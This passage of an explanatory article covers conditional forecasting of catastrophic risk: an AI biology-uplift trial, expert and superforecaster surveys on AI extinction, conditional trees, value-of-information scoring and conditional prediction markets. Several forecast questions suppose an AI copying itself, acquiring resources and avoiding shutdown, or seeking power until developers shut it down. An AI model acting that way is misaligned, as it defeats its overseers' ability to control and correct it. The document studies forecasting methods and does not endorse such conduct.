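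Ranking the groups by their multipliers gives a different order. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* estimates that AI multiplies an average novice's success by between 0.69 and 2.4. That range includes the virologists' 1.3 and, near its upper end, the forecasters' 2.3. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues put the multiplier for a typical task at about 1.4, again with wide uncertainty. The virologists, who were furthest from the actual success rates, may have been closest on how much AI helps. The comparison is rough because a ratio of two medians need not be any one person's forecast. Still, anyone deciding which group to trust should choose beforehand whether success rates or multipliers matter more.

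The sample also limits confidence in the ranking. The order of the groups held in more than 75% of resamples, which Parry and colleagues describe as robust, but it may have failed in nearly a quarter of them. None of their tests found a difference between groups that was significant at the usual 5% level.

Respondents' accuracy in predicting the trial was only weakly related to their views on the larger risk. Parry and colleagues ranked respondents by their accuracy on 12 questions with known answers, using a scoring rule for forecasts given as ranges. The 15 most accurate gave a median 0.18% chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, compared with 0.3% for all 77. Estimates varied far more within each group than between the two. The middle half of all 77 estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. A good score on a nearer question therefore shows that a forecaster understands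 that question, but it is informative about the larger one only as far as the two are connected.

### Comparing announced with actual revisions

A conditional forecast also commits the forecaster to a future estimate. Someone who forecasts a 1.5% risk if AI passes a test is saying that they will give the same figure once they learn it has passed. A grader can check this by asking them again. Their answer shows whether they meant the conditional forecast, but not whether it was accurate, because they could revise exactly as they said they would and both estimates could still be wrong.

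The follow-up survey came close to running this check. Before the trial's results were known, the institute asked respondents how different results would change their estimates of the risk in 2028. Three months later it told them the results, and 65 of the 77 answered again. Twenty-six lowered their risk estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

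Parry and colleagues report a median risk of 0.3% if 5% of participants succeed at the core tasks, and 1.3% if 50% do. They do not say which round of the survey these figures are from. If they are from the first, respondents forecast a risk of about 0.3% for a result close to the real one and later gave 0.2%, which is a good match for such small probabilities.

The match is less impressive beside the other medians. Take a forecaster who holds all of them and expects 27% of the AI group to succeed. If the risk rises in a straight line between the two announced figures, the unconditional estimate before the trial should have been:

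0.3% + (27 − 5) / (50 − 5) × (1.3% − 0.3%) ≈ 0.8%

The announced figures implied that the poor result would lower the median forecast from about 0.8% to 0.3%, but it fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Each median can come from a different person, so there may be no individual who held all these views. But an organizer who collects all the answers from each respondent can check for this kind of mismatch on the day of the survey and ask the respondent which number they would like to change.

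Individual answers would also explain why 30 people did not change their forecasts. Some may have expected a result near 5%, and so had nothing to revise. Others may have thought the trial irrelevant to epidemics. It would be harder to excuse a respondent who had said this result would change their forecast a lot and then left it unchanged. The published medians cannot distinguish these cases, and they would look the same if half the respondents had revised by more than they announced and the other half by less.

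By the second survey, people had one another's forecasts and three months of other news to consider, as well as the trial's results. Parry and colleagues found that risk estimates became much more alike in the second round, which could reflect the shared evidence or a wish not to stand apart. To isolate the effect of the trial, the organizers could have asked for revised estimates immediately after giving its results, before showing people the other forecasts.

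### Why a later panel did not say 1.5%

AI had already matched the top virology team when the follow-up survey began. Before learning the trial's results, the survey's respondents gave a median risk of 0.3%, the same as the experts in the 2025 study had given without that condition. If those experts had meant the 1.5% they gave with the condition, one might have expected the new panel to give a similar figure.

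The comparison is suggestive at best, because the follow-up survey had different respondents. The 0.3% and 1.5% in the 2025 study are medians for experts alone, whereas superforecasters made up almost two-fifths of the later panel. The later question was also broader, covering any human-caused outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Counting damage can only raise the probability, so the broader wording makes the low answer more surprising.

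New evidence may explain some of the gap, but respondents gave the 0.3% figure before seeing the trial's results, so those results cannot explain it. Respondents may have known of safeguards that companies had since introduced, or have come to doubt that success on a written test carries over to practical work. The trial's results later gave them good reason for that doubt. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) compares the trial with another experiment, in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate on written biology tasks as novices without it.

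A forecaster could have given 1.5% sincerely and still ended up much lower. Suppose they thought that, if AI passed the test, there was an even chance that it would also be of real practical help to an attacker. They put the risk at 2.7% if it was and 0.3% if it wasn't:

0.5 × 2.7% + 0.5 × 0.3% = 1.5%

After the trial, they reduce the chance of practical help to 10%:

0.1 × 2.7% + 0.9 × 0.3% = 0.54%

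This forecaster has not contradicted the original 1.5% forecast, which averaged over whether the test was a good guide to practical ability. The trial supplied evidence on that point. The same study also collected forecasts conditional on a direct measure of practical ability, namely that AI had enabled half of non-experts to produce influenza virus. About 5% of novices completed the trial's core tasks, so that condition was probably far from met in mid-2025, even though AI had passed the written test.

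The trial's evidence is also dated. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), noted that four new frontier models came out while it was running, and that 40% of participants never uploaded an image to the AI, though doing so might have helped them find mistakes. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the mid-2025 models often gave participants wrong advice and that 2026 models do better. The forecaster in the example might now raise the 10% again. Since the forecast concerns 2028, it should have allowed from the start for AI to improve after the trial.

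### Repeating the question

METR's author proposes running such trials about twice a year. The first cost $1.9 million, and the author considers finding a capable team a bigger obstacle than money. The follow-up panel has already forecast the AI group's success rate in repeat trials, with medians of 7% for 2026 and 11% for 2030. If nobody runs a trial in 2026, a grader will have to annul that year's forecast.

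A repeat of the same size would make it hard to tell forecasters apart. For 2026, the middle half of the forecasts ranged from 6% to 7.5%, and in a group of 77, only a result of exactly five successes would fall in that range. Forecasts for individual tasks would be easier to grade because more people succeed at them, but they would less directly address whether a beginner can do the whole job. Organizers therefore have to weigh how quickly a question can be graded against how much its answer would reveal about the larger risk.

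Asking people again is slow, and some always drop out, as 12 of the 77 did here. The institute now also puts its questions to AI models. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard that takes the median forecast of four leading models. The dashboard runs weekly, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). Its epidemic thresholds can be met through illness or economic damage as well as deaths, with $220 billion in damage counting the same as 100,000 deaths, so its epidemic forecasts do not continue either earlier survey.

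The dashboard does include a conditional forecast that can be used to check whether models revise their risk forecasts as announced. On September 10, 2026, the models' median forecast was that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, would be 176 in six months. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take the median from 0.47% to about 0.67%. In March 2027 anyone will be able to look up the score and compare the new risk forecasts with the announced ones. But the dashboard always uses the highest-scoring models, which may be different by then, so the institute would have to keep querying the four it used in September.

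## Finding the conditions behind a disagreement about extinction

In the epidemic studies, researchers chose the conditions and forecasters supplied the probabilities. Two other projects by the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to find the conditions themselves. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together people who disagreed about AI and had them look for nearer-term events that might explain why. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed experts separately, then measured how much the events the experts named would change a forecast.

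### The adversarial collaboration

The first project followed the 2022 tournament, in which four months of discussion barely changed either side's views (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). Some commentators suspected that the superforecasters had never properly understood the case for worrying about AI. The institute tested this with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds.

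It recruited 22 people for April and May 2023. The 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had each given extinction by AI less than a 1% chance in the tournament. The 11 people in the concerned group were mostly AI safety researchers. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended them. Both groups forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

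The project lasted eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each of them had a video call with someone from the other group. On the calls they summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes, which are nearer-term questions whose answers would change their forecasts. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned 33 of them into questions for forecasts of about ten minutes each, and developed four for forecasts of about an hour each. For each crux, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened.

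By the end, each group could summarize the other's arguments well, but they still disagreed. The skeptics' median forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public responded to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. One of the three had not noticed that their original forecast of 21% depended on an unstated condition about regulation. They lowered it to 18% and wrote of regulation, "I did not really include this as part of my original model".

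Small changes of mind are common in adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

The best crux for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers paired each skeptic with each concerned participant. For the median pair, they expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points, or about 5%.

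The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* explains why this question mattered to both groups. The skeptics distrusted theoretical arguments but would take a demonstration seriously, while the concerned group would be reassured if years passed without one. Even this question could be hard to resolve. A reader of the institute's summary asked whether an AI counts as avoiding shutdown if it merely rents space for copies of itself from several cloud companies, or only if it can break into secure computing clusters, which is much harder.

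### Why one answer closes so little of the gap

If a single hidden condition explained the disagreement, the two groups would agree once they knew whether it held. Suppose everyone thought the risk was 25% under some condition and 0.1% otherwise. The concerned group's 20% forecast would then imply a probability of about 80% for the condition, and the skeptics' 0.12% forecast would imply less than 0.1%. None of the cruxes due by 2030 came close to closing the gap between the groups.

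There is also a mathematical reason to expect little from any crux. Let *a* be the concerned forecaster's risk estimate, *a*₁ the estimate if the crux happens and *a*₀ the estimate if it does not, and let *b*, *b*₁ and *b*₀ be the skeptic's. If both give the crux the same probability *p*, the law of total probability implies:

*p*(*a*₁ − *b*₁) + (1 − *p*)(*a*₀ − *b*₀) = *a* − *b*

If two people agree on how likely a crux is, learning the answer will, on average, leave the gap between their forecasts unchanged. A crux can therefore narrow the expected gap only if they disagree about how likely it is.

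For example, take a concerned forecaster who gives a crux a 50% chance, with a risk of 25% if it happens and 15% if it doesn't. A skeptic gives it a 10% chance, with risks of 0.6% and 0.07%. The institute's method weights the outcomes by a compromise between the two probabilities, the geometric mean of the odds, which here is 25%. The expected gap falls from 19.9 points to:

0.25 × (25 − 0.6) + 0.75 × (15 − 0.07) ≈ 17.3 points

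If the crux happens, the gap widens to 24.4 points. It narrows only if the crux doesn't happen, which surprises the concerned forecaster and makes them less worried.

The groups did disagree sharply about what would happen after 2030. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic expected this in 2450. Questions that resolve by 2030 can provide little evidence about a date that distant. Over the next thousand years, the groups gave similar probabilities that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. The median was 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. Some of this agreement could come from the wider range of outcomes instead of the longer period. But when the researchers asked about AI killing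 more than 60% of humanity before 2100, the medians were still 32% and 1%, so widening the outcome does not by itself bring the groups together. Much of the disagreement seems to be about the speed of change, and the skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly.

### How to build a conditional tree

A conditional tree connects a distant outcome to nearer events, with a forecast for each way the events could turn out. McCaslin and colleagues built theirs from interviews with three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI or existential risk. The outcome was AI-caused extinction by 2100, with the same 5,000-survivor threshold as in the 2022 tournament.

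Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewee first gave a probability of extinction, then suggested events that might happen by an early date, usually 2030, and would greatly increase that probability. The interviewee had to consider each event at least 10% likely. The interviewee chose the best one, made it more specific and gave a new probability of extinction assuming it had happened. The interviewer then repeated the exercise for later dates, often 2050 and 2070, assuming the earlier events had happened. Interviewees who started with a very high risk could name events that would lower it.

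A team of question writers turned the ideas into 75 questions with exact rules for resolution, which could change their meaning. For example, one expert had named the arrival of advanced AI that makes plans and understands its strategic position, as the researcher Joe Carlsmith defines it. The question became whether Carlsmith will say, by 2030, that he is at least 90% confident such an AI exists. That is easier to check, but the answer also depends on how cautious Carlsmith is.

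Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. All eight had taken part in the adversarial collaboration, so they knew the arguments. The researchers used their answers, along with rankings by colleagues standing in for concerned experts, to choose questions for a longer survey. In that survey, the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question. Including a later supplement, they rated 13 questions from the interviews and ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Eleven concerned experts each rated a few of the questions.

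The survey checked the answers for consistency. The probability of the event multiplied by the risk given the event cannot exceed the overall risk. Respondents often broke this rule at first, and the survey asked them to revise their answers.

### The value of information

An event that would change a forecast enormously is a poor crux if it almost certainly won't happen, and so is a likely event that would change nothing. Value of information combines the two considerations. Write *U* for extinction and *c* for the crux. The appendix to *Conditional Trees* defines the value as the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

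VOI = P(*c*) × D(P(*U* | *c*), P(*U*)) + P(not *c*) × D(P(*U* | not *c*), P(*U*))

D(*p*, *q*) = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

This is the improvement a forecaster expects in their logarithmic score on *U* from learning whether *c* happens. The most anyone could gain is the value of learning *U* itself, which is the entropy of the original forecast *q*:

Maximum = −*q* ln *q* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*)

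McCaslin and colleagues report each score as a percentage of this maximum. Otherwise, a forecaster who starts near zero would always appear to learn very little.

The institute's summary of the adversarial collaboration describes a crux for a concerned forecaster who starts at 25%. The crux has a 20% chance of happening, and the risk becomes 6.2% if it does and 29.7% if it does not. The branches average back to the starting forecast, as they should:

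0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

The divergence is 0.123 if the crux happens and 0.0057 if it does not, so:

VOI = 0.2 × 0.123 + 0.8 × 0.0057 ≈ 0.029

The maximum for a 25% forecast is 0.562, so this crux scores about 5%. In the summary's other example, the crux again has a 20% chance of occurring, and a skeptic who starts at 1% moves to 3.37% if it occurs and 0.41% if it doesn't. The absolute changes are much smaller, but the score is higher, about 9.5%. At least half the participants in each group of the collaboration had at least one crux that scored 5 to 10% or more.

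A crux scores zero if the forecast is the same whether or not the crux occurs. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data, for example, a skeptic with the alias Eve gave a 15% chance that there would be both costly AI-assisted cyberattacks and a breach that killed or injured at least a hundred people. Eve put the risk of catastrophe at 3% whether or not this happened.

The surveys asked respondents for only three of the four numbers: the overall risk, the probability of the crux, and the risk if the crux happened. The researchers calculated the fourth, the risk if the crux did not happen, from the other three. The probability-weighted average of the two conditional risks therefore always equals the overall risk, but nobody confirmed that respondents believed the calculated figure.

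### Which questions scored well

These are the superforecasters' five highest-scoring questions, the two best from the platforms and, for comparison, one about an AI arms race:

| Question | Due | Source | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and experts find that the world's response has not reduced the risk | 2050 | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems keep many people from their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
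| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI after it seeks power | 2050 | Interviews | 1.59% |
| Experts judge that extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible and cheap | 2030 | Interviews | 1.37% |
| OpenAI announces that it has solved the alignment of superintelligence | 2027 | Platforms | 0.28% |
| AI passes a demanding version of the Turing test | 2030 | Platforms | 0.27% |
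| AI arms race with no clear leader | 2030 | Interviews | 0.26% |

Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = .025). For later questions the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The comparison favors the interview questions. The researchers picked most of them from the 75 because they seemed promising as cruxes, and drew two at random from the lower-ranked half. They chose the platform questions for popularity, and people visit those sites partly for fun. Two of the popular questions, about AI making movies and language models playing chess, scored 0.00%. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that deliberately searching for informative questions should work better than taking questions from sites that don't select for them.

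The low score for an arms race is surprising if racing makes AI much more dangerous. Both the superforecasters and the concerned experts gave the arms race a probability of just under 40%, and neither group's risk estimate changed much if it happened. They may have thought a race makes little difference. But the question can resolve "yes" because of high government spending in the United States and China, or high private investment without a dominant company, whether or not anyone cuts safety work to be first. A respondent who feared such cuts might reasonably have treated the question as uninformative.

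The groups valued different questions. Concerned experts gave their highest score, 14.71%, to whether the world would still lack an aligned AGI in 2070. The superforecasters gave it 0.37%, and on average they were slightly less worried if there was no aligned AGI, probably because they took that as a sign that there would be no AGI at all. The condition covers both a world with only dangerous AGI and a world with none, and the two groups seem to have had different worlds in mind.

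### How far to trust the scores

With eight respondents, one person can determine a ranking. The score of 3.55% for AI systems that shut people out of ordinary life depends on a superforecaster who gave this a 0.5% chance but would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That answer alone scores 25%. The other seven average about 0.5%. It also implies that if the event does *not* happen by 2030, the risk should fall to:

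(0.1% − 0.005 × 10%) / 0.995 ≈ 0.05%

So this forecaster would have to halve the estimate if something they already thought 99.5% certain turned out to be true. Two months earlier, in the one-minute round, the same person's answers to the same question had produced a score of only 1.8%.

The nine-times result does not depend entirely on this answer. Without it, the average score of the interview questions due by 2030 falls from about 1.2% to 0.8%, still more than six times the platform average of 0.12%. The ranking of individual questions is much less certain, because McCaslin and colleagues found no significant difference between any two of them after correcting for multiple comparisons.

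The researchers could also compare the superforecasters' one-minute and 20-minute answers. For questions due by 2030, the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.03. Everyone's answers in the quick round made deep learning revenue worthless as a crux, yet it ranked second in the longer survey. The correlation for later questions was 0.99, but that is probably because an extreme answer about the million deaths dominated both rounds. Some change is natural when people think for longer, and the wording of a few questions had also changed. But the researchers used the quick round to choose questions for the longer survey, so they may have discarded better ones. The quick round worked no better for the concerned experts. A question about AI making purchases on its own, which the researchers had included at random from the lower half, ranked second among those due by 2030.

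In a later exercise, seven of the superforecasters forecast the risk under all sixteen combinations of outcomes for four of the top questions. Their average estimate would be 10.7 times as high as before if all four events happened, and 0.3 times as high if none did. These forecasts are more useful to a grader, who will be able to look up the ones for whichever combination occurs.

By then, their average unconditional risk had risen from 0.25% in July 2023 to 0.94%, because two of the seven had roughly quadrupled their estimates. None of the four events had happened. News about AI or the work of thinking through sixteen scenarios may have changed their minds. Either way, the largest recorded change in these forecasts came from something other than the chosen cruxes.

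We don't yet know whether people will revise their forecasts as their trees imply. The epidemic panel's follow-up checked this only roughly, and the trees' first events are not due until 2030. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking participants for new forecasts then.

### Reducing the labor

The study required more than 20 interviews, 75 carefully written questions and hundreds of conditional forecasts, which is a lot of work for one subject. The experts were happy to suggest events but less willing to rate the resulting questions. McCaslin and colleagues recommend holding shorter interviews, drawing one or two questions from each, and using language models to help.

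*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes and resolves forecasting questions at scale. Such a system could take over much of the question writers' job, but a conditional tree also needs people to say which events would change their minds, and by how much. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used language models to structure a dispute about whether people overestimate the number of minority faces in a display, and to propose experiments. Psychologists can settle such a dispute with an experiment, but people who disagree about extinction have to wait for indirect evidence.

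### Conditions that everyone takes for granted

Both methods look for questions with uncertain answers, so a condition that everybody is sure of scores close to zero, however much the forecast depends on it. Suppose a forecaster with a 20% risk of extinction is 99% sure that no catastrophe will halt AI development, and thinks the risk would be zero if one did. Learning whether such a catastrophe happens would score less than half a percent of the maximum, though the whole 20% depends on the answer. The interviews would also have excluded the catastrophe, since its 1% probability is below their 10% threshold.

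A less certain condition can score well for each person and still fail to explain why they disagree. In the adversarial collaboration, the median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Much of the risk in both groups' forecasts disappears if powerful AI doesn't arrive, but their probabilities that it will are too similar to account for the gap between the forecasts.

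Some premises cannot become forecasting questions. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of arguments about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts the differences into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. An event in 2030 might settle a factual dispute, but it won't settle what ought to count as a catastrophe.

The institute has also suggested looking for "red and green flags", events that would greatly change a forecast even if they are very unlikely. These could include the wars and pandemics that the 10% rule leaves out, if somebody thinks of them. The participant who left regulation out of the model could not have named it as a flag either, which is a reason to have someone else review a forecaster's assumptions.

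## Conditional prediction markets and what their prices mean

Building the conditional trees required recruiting forecasters and questioning them about each condition. A conditional prediction market is open to anyone who wants to bet on what will happen if a condition holds. Organizers often run two side by side, one for if the condition holds and one for if it doesn't. The difference between the two prices can be a very poor estimate of the condition's effect.

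### Refunds and conditional pairs

In an ordinary prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 12 cents suggests a probability of about 12%. In a conditional market, the organizer cancels all the trades and refunds the stakes if the condition fails. If someone pays *x* for a contract on outcome A under condition B, their expected profit is:

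P(B) × (P(A | B) − *x*)

The trader therefore breaks even on average when *x* equals P(A | B), however unlikely B is. But the expected profit from correcting a wrong price shrinks as B becomes less likely. If B has a 5% chance of happening, a trader who spots a wrong price can expect to earn a twentieth of what they would earn from the same error in an ordinary market.

Metaculus, where forecasters compete for scores instead of betting, introduced conditional pairs in February 2023. Metaculus (2023) calls the condition the parent question and the outcome the child question. In its launch example, the parent asked whether Bing would reach 5% of the search market by March 2024, and the child asked whether Alphabet's market value would fall below $1 trillion by 2025. Forecasters gave a 56% chance of that fall if Bing reached 5% and 44% if it did not. Metaculus scores only the branch that occurs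 and annuls the other. It later allowed forecasters to answer child questions with numbers and dates.

### The Conditional Cup

Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* (2023) was a tournament of about 60 such pairs, which ran from October 18, 2023 to December 31, 2024. Metaculus announced the winners in February 2025 but does not appear to have published any overall measure of accuracy. A list of winners shows who did best, not whether anyone did well. The results of individual pairs are public, and these are five of them:

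| Condition | Outcome | Forecast if condition met | Forecast if not | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model passes a test of autonomous replication before 2025 | Training paused over a dangerous capability | 3% | 1% | Condition failed, no pause |
| AI wins a coding competition in 2024 | Open-source AI reaches the frontier | 20% | 20% | Condition failed, outcome occurred |
| US bans TikTok or forces its sale | US–China treaty on AI | 1% | 5% | Condition met, no treaty |
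| Biden announces withdrawal before July 15, 2024 | Democrat wins the presidency | 48% | 39% | Condition failed, Democrat lost |
| Trump removed or blocked from a primary ballot | Trump wins the nomination | 98% | 99% | Condition failed, Trump won it |

The number of forecasters ranged from 11 for the Metaculus pair on a treaty to 95 for the one on Trump. Five pairs are too few to judge the tournament. In the Metaculus pair on autonomous replication, 28 people thought that a model passing the test would triple the chance of a pause, to 3%, but no model passed, so that forecast was never scored.

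The largest error was on open-source AI, where the forecast that counted had a Brier score of 0.64. The 18 people who answered that Metaculus pair gave 20% in both branches, so the condition does not explain the error.

Biden withdrew on July 21, six days after the deadline in the Metaculus pair. The 48% forecast was therefore annulled, even though its condition was nearly met, and forecasters were scored on their 39% forecast, which was conditional on Biden still running in mid-July. Even with a later deadline, the result would not have shown whether a withdrawal raised the Democrats' chances by nine points.

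### AI risk conditionals on offer

Traders on Manifold, a site that uses play money called mana, can bet on extinction by 2100 under conditions from the conditional trees study. These are some of the prices in Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*:

| Condition | Extinction risk if it happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems shut many people out of ordinary life by 2030 | 34% | 8% |
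| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years until 2030 | 13% | 5% |
| Developers shut down an AI for seeking power by 2050 | 45% | 13% |

Another pair puts the risk at 66% if there is an AI catastrophe by 2050 and the world responds inadequately, and at 4% if it responds well.

The market has had only two traders, and its prices are barely consistent. By the law of total probability, the overall risk must lie between the two figures in each row. Only 13% satisfies this for both the revenue row and the shutdown row. An overall risk of 13% would mean that revenue is certain to keep doubling and that no developer will ever shut down an AI for seeking power. In a busy market, someone would have made money by correcting these prices.

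In an older conditional question from Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), 241 forecasters gave a 45% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the human population by at least 95%. In Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022), the median forecast for when the last human would die is 2046, but nobody would be alive to score the forecasts if that condition were met.

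None of these questions is conditional on no pause in AI development, so they can't be compared directly with a forecast like AI 2027's. Other markets are on whether a pause will happen. Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*, which covers the period before 2034, stood at 23% with nine traders.

Kalshi, an exchange where people bet real money, has a contract on pauses by individual companies. Under the rules in Kalshi's *AIPAUSE*, it pays out if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind pauses work on any model, or any other AI research, for safety reasons. One company shelving one small model would be enough, which is a much weaker condition than a slowdown that could delay a superhuman coder. In early June 2026 the price for a pause before 2027 was 10%, as listed in ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?*

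### A price that makes a pause look dangerous

Suppose an exchange opened two markets on AI catastrophe, one conditional on a pause and one conditional on no pause. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance of a serious warning incident, and that governments impose a pause with 90% probability after an incident and 5% otherwise. Without a pause, the risk of catastrophe is 30% after an incident and 5% otherwise. A pause halves the risk in either case.

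| Incident | Pause | Probability | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 15% |
| Yes | No | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 30% |
| No | Yes | 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 | 2.5% |
| No | No | 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 | 5% |

Traders who know all this will price the two contracts at the conditional probabilities:

P(catastrophe | pause) = (0.18 × 0.15 + 0.04 × 0.025) / 0.22 ≈ 12.7%

P(catastrophe | no pause) = (0.02 × 0.30 + 0.76 × 0.05) / 0.78 ≈ 5.6%

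A newspaper could report that markets expect a pause to more than double the risk, even though every trader believes that a pause halves it. The prices show a higher risk given a pause because a pause is evidence of an incident. About 82% of the worlds with a pause have had an incident, compared with under 3% of the worlds without a pause.

A government that is deciding whether to pause needs the causal probability, written P(A | do(B)), which is the chance of A if somebody brings B about regardless of what else has happened. If a government imposed a pause whether or not there was an incident, the risk would be:

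P(catastrophe | do(pause)) = 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 5%

If it ruled out a pause whatever happened, the risk would be 10%.

Someone who sold the pause contract at 5 cents, the causal figure, would lose money on average, so traders have good reason to keep the price near 12.7 cents. A grader should also use 12.7%, because it is the correct probability of the outcome given that a pause happens, but should not treat it as an estimate of the pause's effect.

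Manifold prices imply a 45% chance of extinction if developers shut down an AI for seeking power and a 13% chance if they don't. The gap is probably there because a shutdown would be evidence that AI systems had started to seek power. Few people would conclude from these prices that developers should leave such an AI running.

### Dynomight's case against decision markets

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that conditional markets could help run a government. Under his proposal, futarchy, voters would choose the goals, and officials would adopt the policies that the markets predicted would serve those goals best. In June 2025, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that futarchy can't work as usually described, because the prices reflect conditional probabilities and decisions require causal ones. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* had made the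 general point ten years earlier.

Dynomight gives an example of a misleading price involving Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, and Robyn Denholm, who chairs Tesla's board. Suppose traders think a new chief executive would slightly raise the share price, but they have heard a rumor that Denholm wants to ruin Musk. If she fires him, the rumor is probably true, and she may also damage the company. Traders would then expect a lower share price if Musk goes, even though they think replacing him would itself raise the price.

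Dynomight argues that making the decision depend on the prices alone would not fully solve the problem, even though the decision could then no longer reveal what Denholm is thinking. The example is a bent coin that is equally likely to have a 20% or a 60% chance of landing heads. A contract that pays $1 for heads is worth 40 cents. But if the seller will first scan the coin, and will refund the buyer unless heads is at least as likely as tails, the contract is worth 60 cents. A market that decides whether to flip the coin acts as a less reliable scanner, because other traders may know more about the coin than the buyer does.

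Dynomight also proved that no payout formula can fix this within a single market that cancels bets below some price. Two people who agree about everything that happens when the bets stand will bid the same amount, even if they disagree about what would have happened otherwise, because nobody is paid for being right about the canceled case. The theorem rules out a guarantee of honest bids, but it does not show that the best option will usually have the lower price.

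### The two-coin market

Later in 2025, Manifold user Bolton Bailey tested one of Dynomight's thought experiments with a real market. Coin A had a 60% chance of heads. Coin B was a trick coin, with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Bailey would reveal which side coin B always landed on 24 hours before trading closed. He would then flip the coin with the higher price, pay out if it landed heads, and refund bets on the other coin.

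Coin A was the better bet before the reveal, but traders soon pushed coin B to 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article in Manifold's newsletter. Another user set up derivative markets to try to correct the prices, but the gap remained.

The traders were behaving sensibly. If coin B turned out to be always heads, its price would rise to almost $1, Bailey would flip it, and they would win. If it was always tails, the price would collapse and they would get their money back. The only danger was that Bailey might end up flipping the wrong coin. If that has probability α whichever kind of coin B is, a contract on B is worth:

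0.59(1 − α) / (0.59(1 − α) + 0.41α)

If the chance of a wrong choice, α, is zero, the contract is worth $1. A price of 90 cents corresponds to an α of about 14%. If α is 50%, the choice of coin is random and the price falls to the unbiased 59 cents, which illustrates why randomized decisions can remove the bias.

Choosing coin B based on the early prices would have lowered the chance of heads by only one percentage point, because Dynomight made the two coins almost equal. But coin B would have looked better even against a coin with an 80% chance of heads, and flipping B before the reveal would then have lowered the chance of heads by 21 points.

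### Hanson's reply

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that the coin prices were badly biased and that acting on them would be a mistake. He says the bias arises because the decision depends on information that arrives after traders set the price. He calls this decision selection bias and says he has discussed it since 1999. His remedy is to let people with inside information trade, and to announce each decision shortly before making it, so that traders need not worry about what the decision-maker might learn in the meantime.

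*Decision Conditional Prices Reflect Causal Chances* gives Hanson's more general argument. If traders know everything the decision-maker knows, the decision tells them nothing new, so the conditional and causal probabilities are the same. This is correct, as the pause example shows. Suppose the government opens its markets after everyone knows whether there has been an incident. If there has, the prices will be 15% with a pause and 30% without one. If there hasn't, they will be 2.5% and 5%. Either way, the prices correctly show that a pause halves the risk.

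Bailey's market supports both Dynomight and Hanson. Dynomight correctly predicted the prices before the reveal, but concedes that they reflected the true chances by the close, as Hanson would expect.

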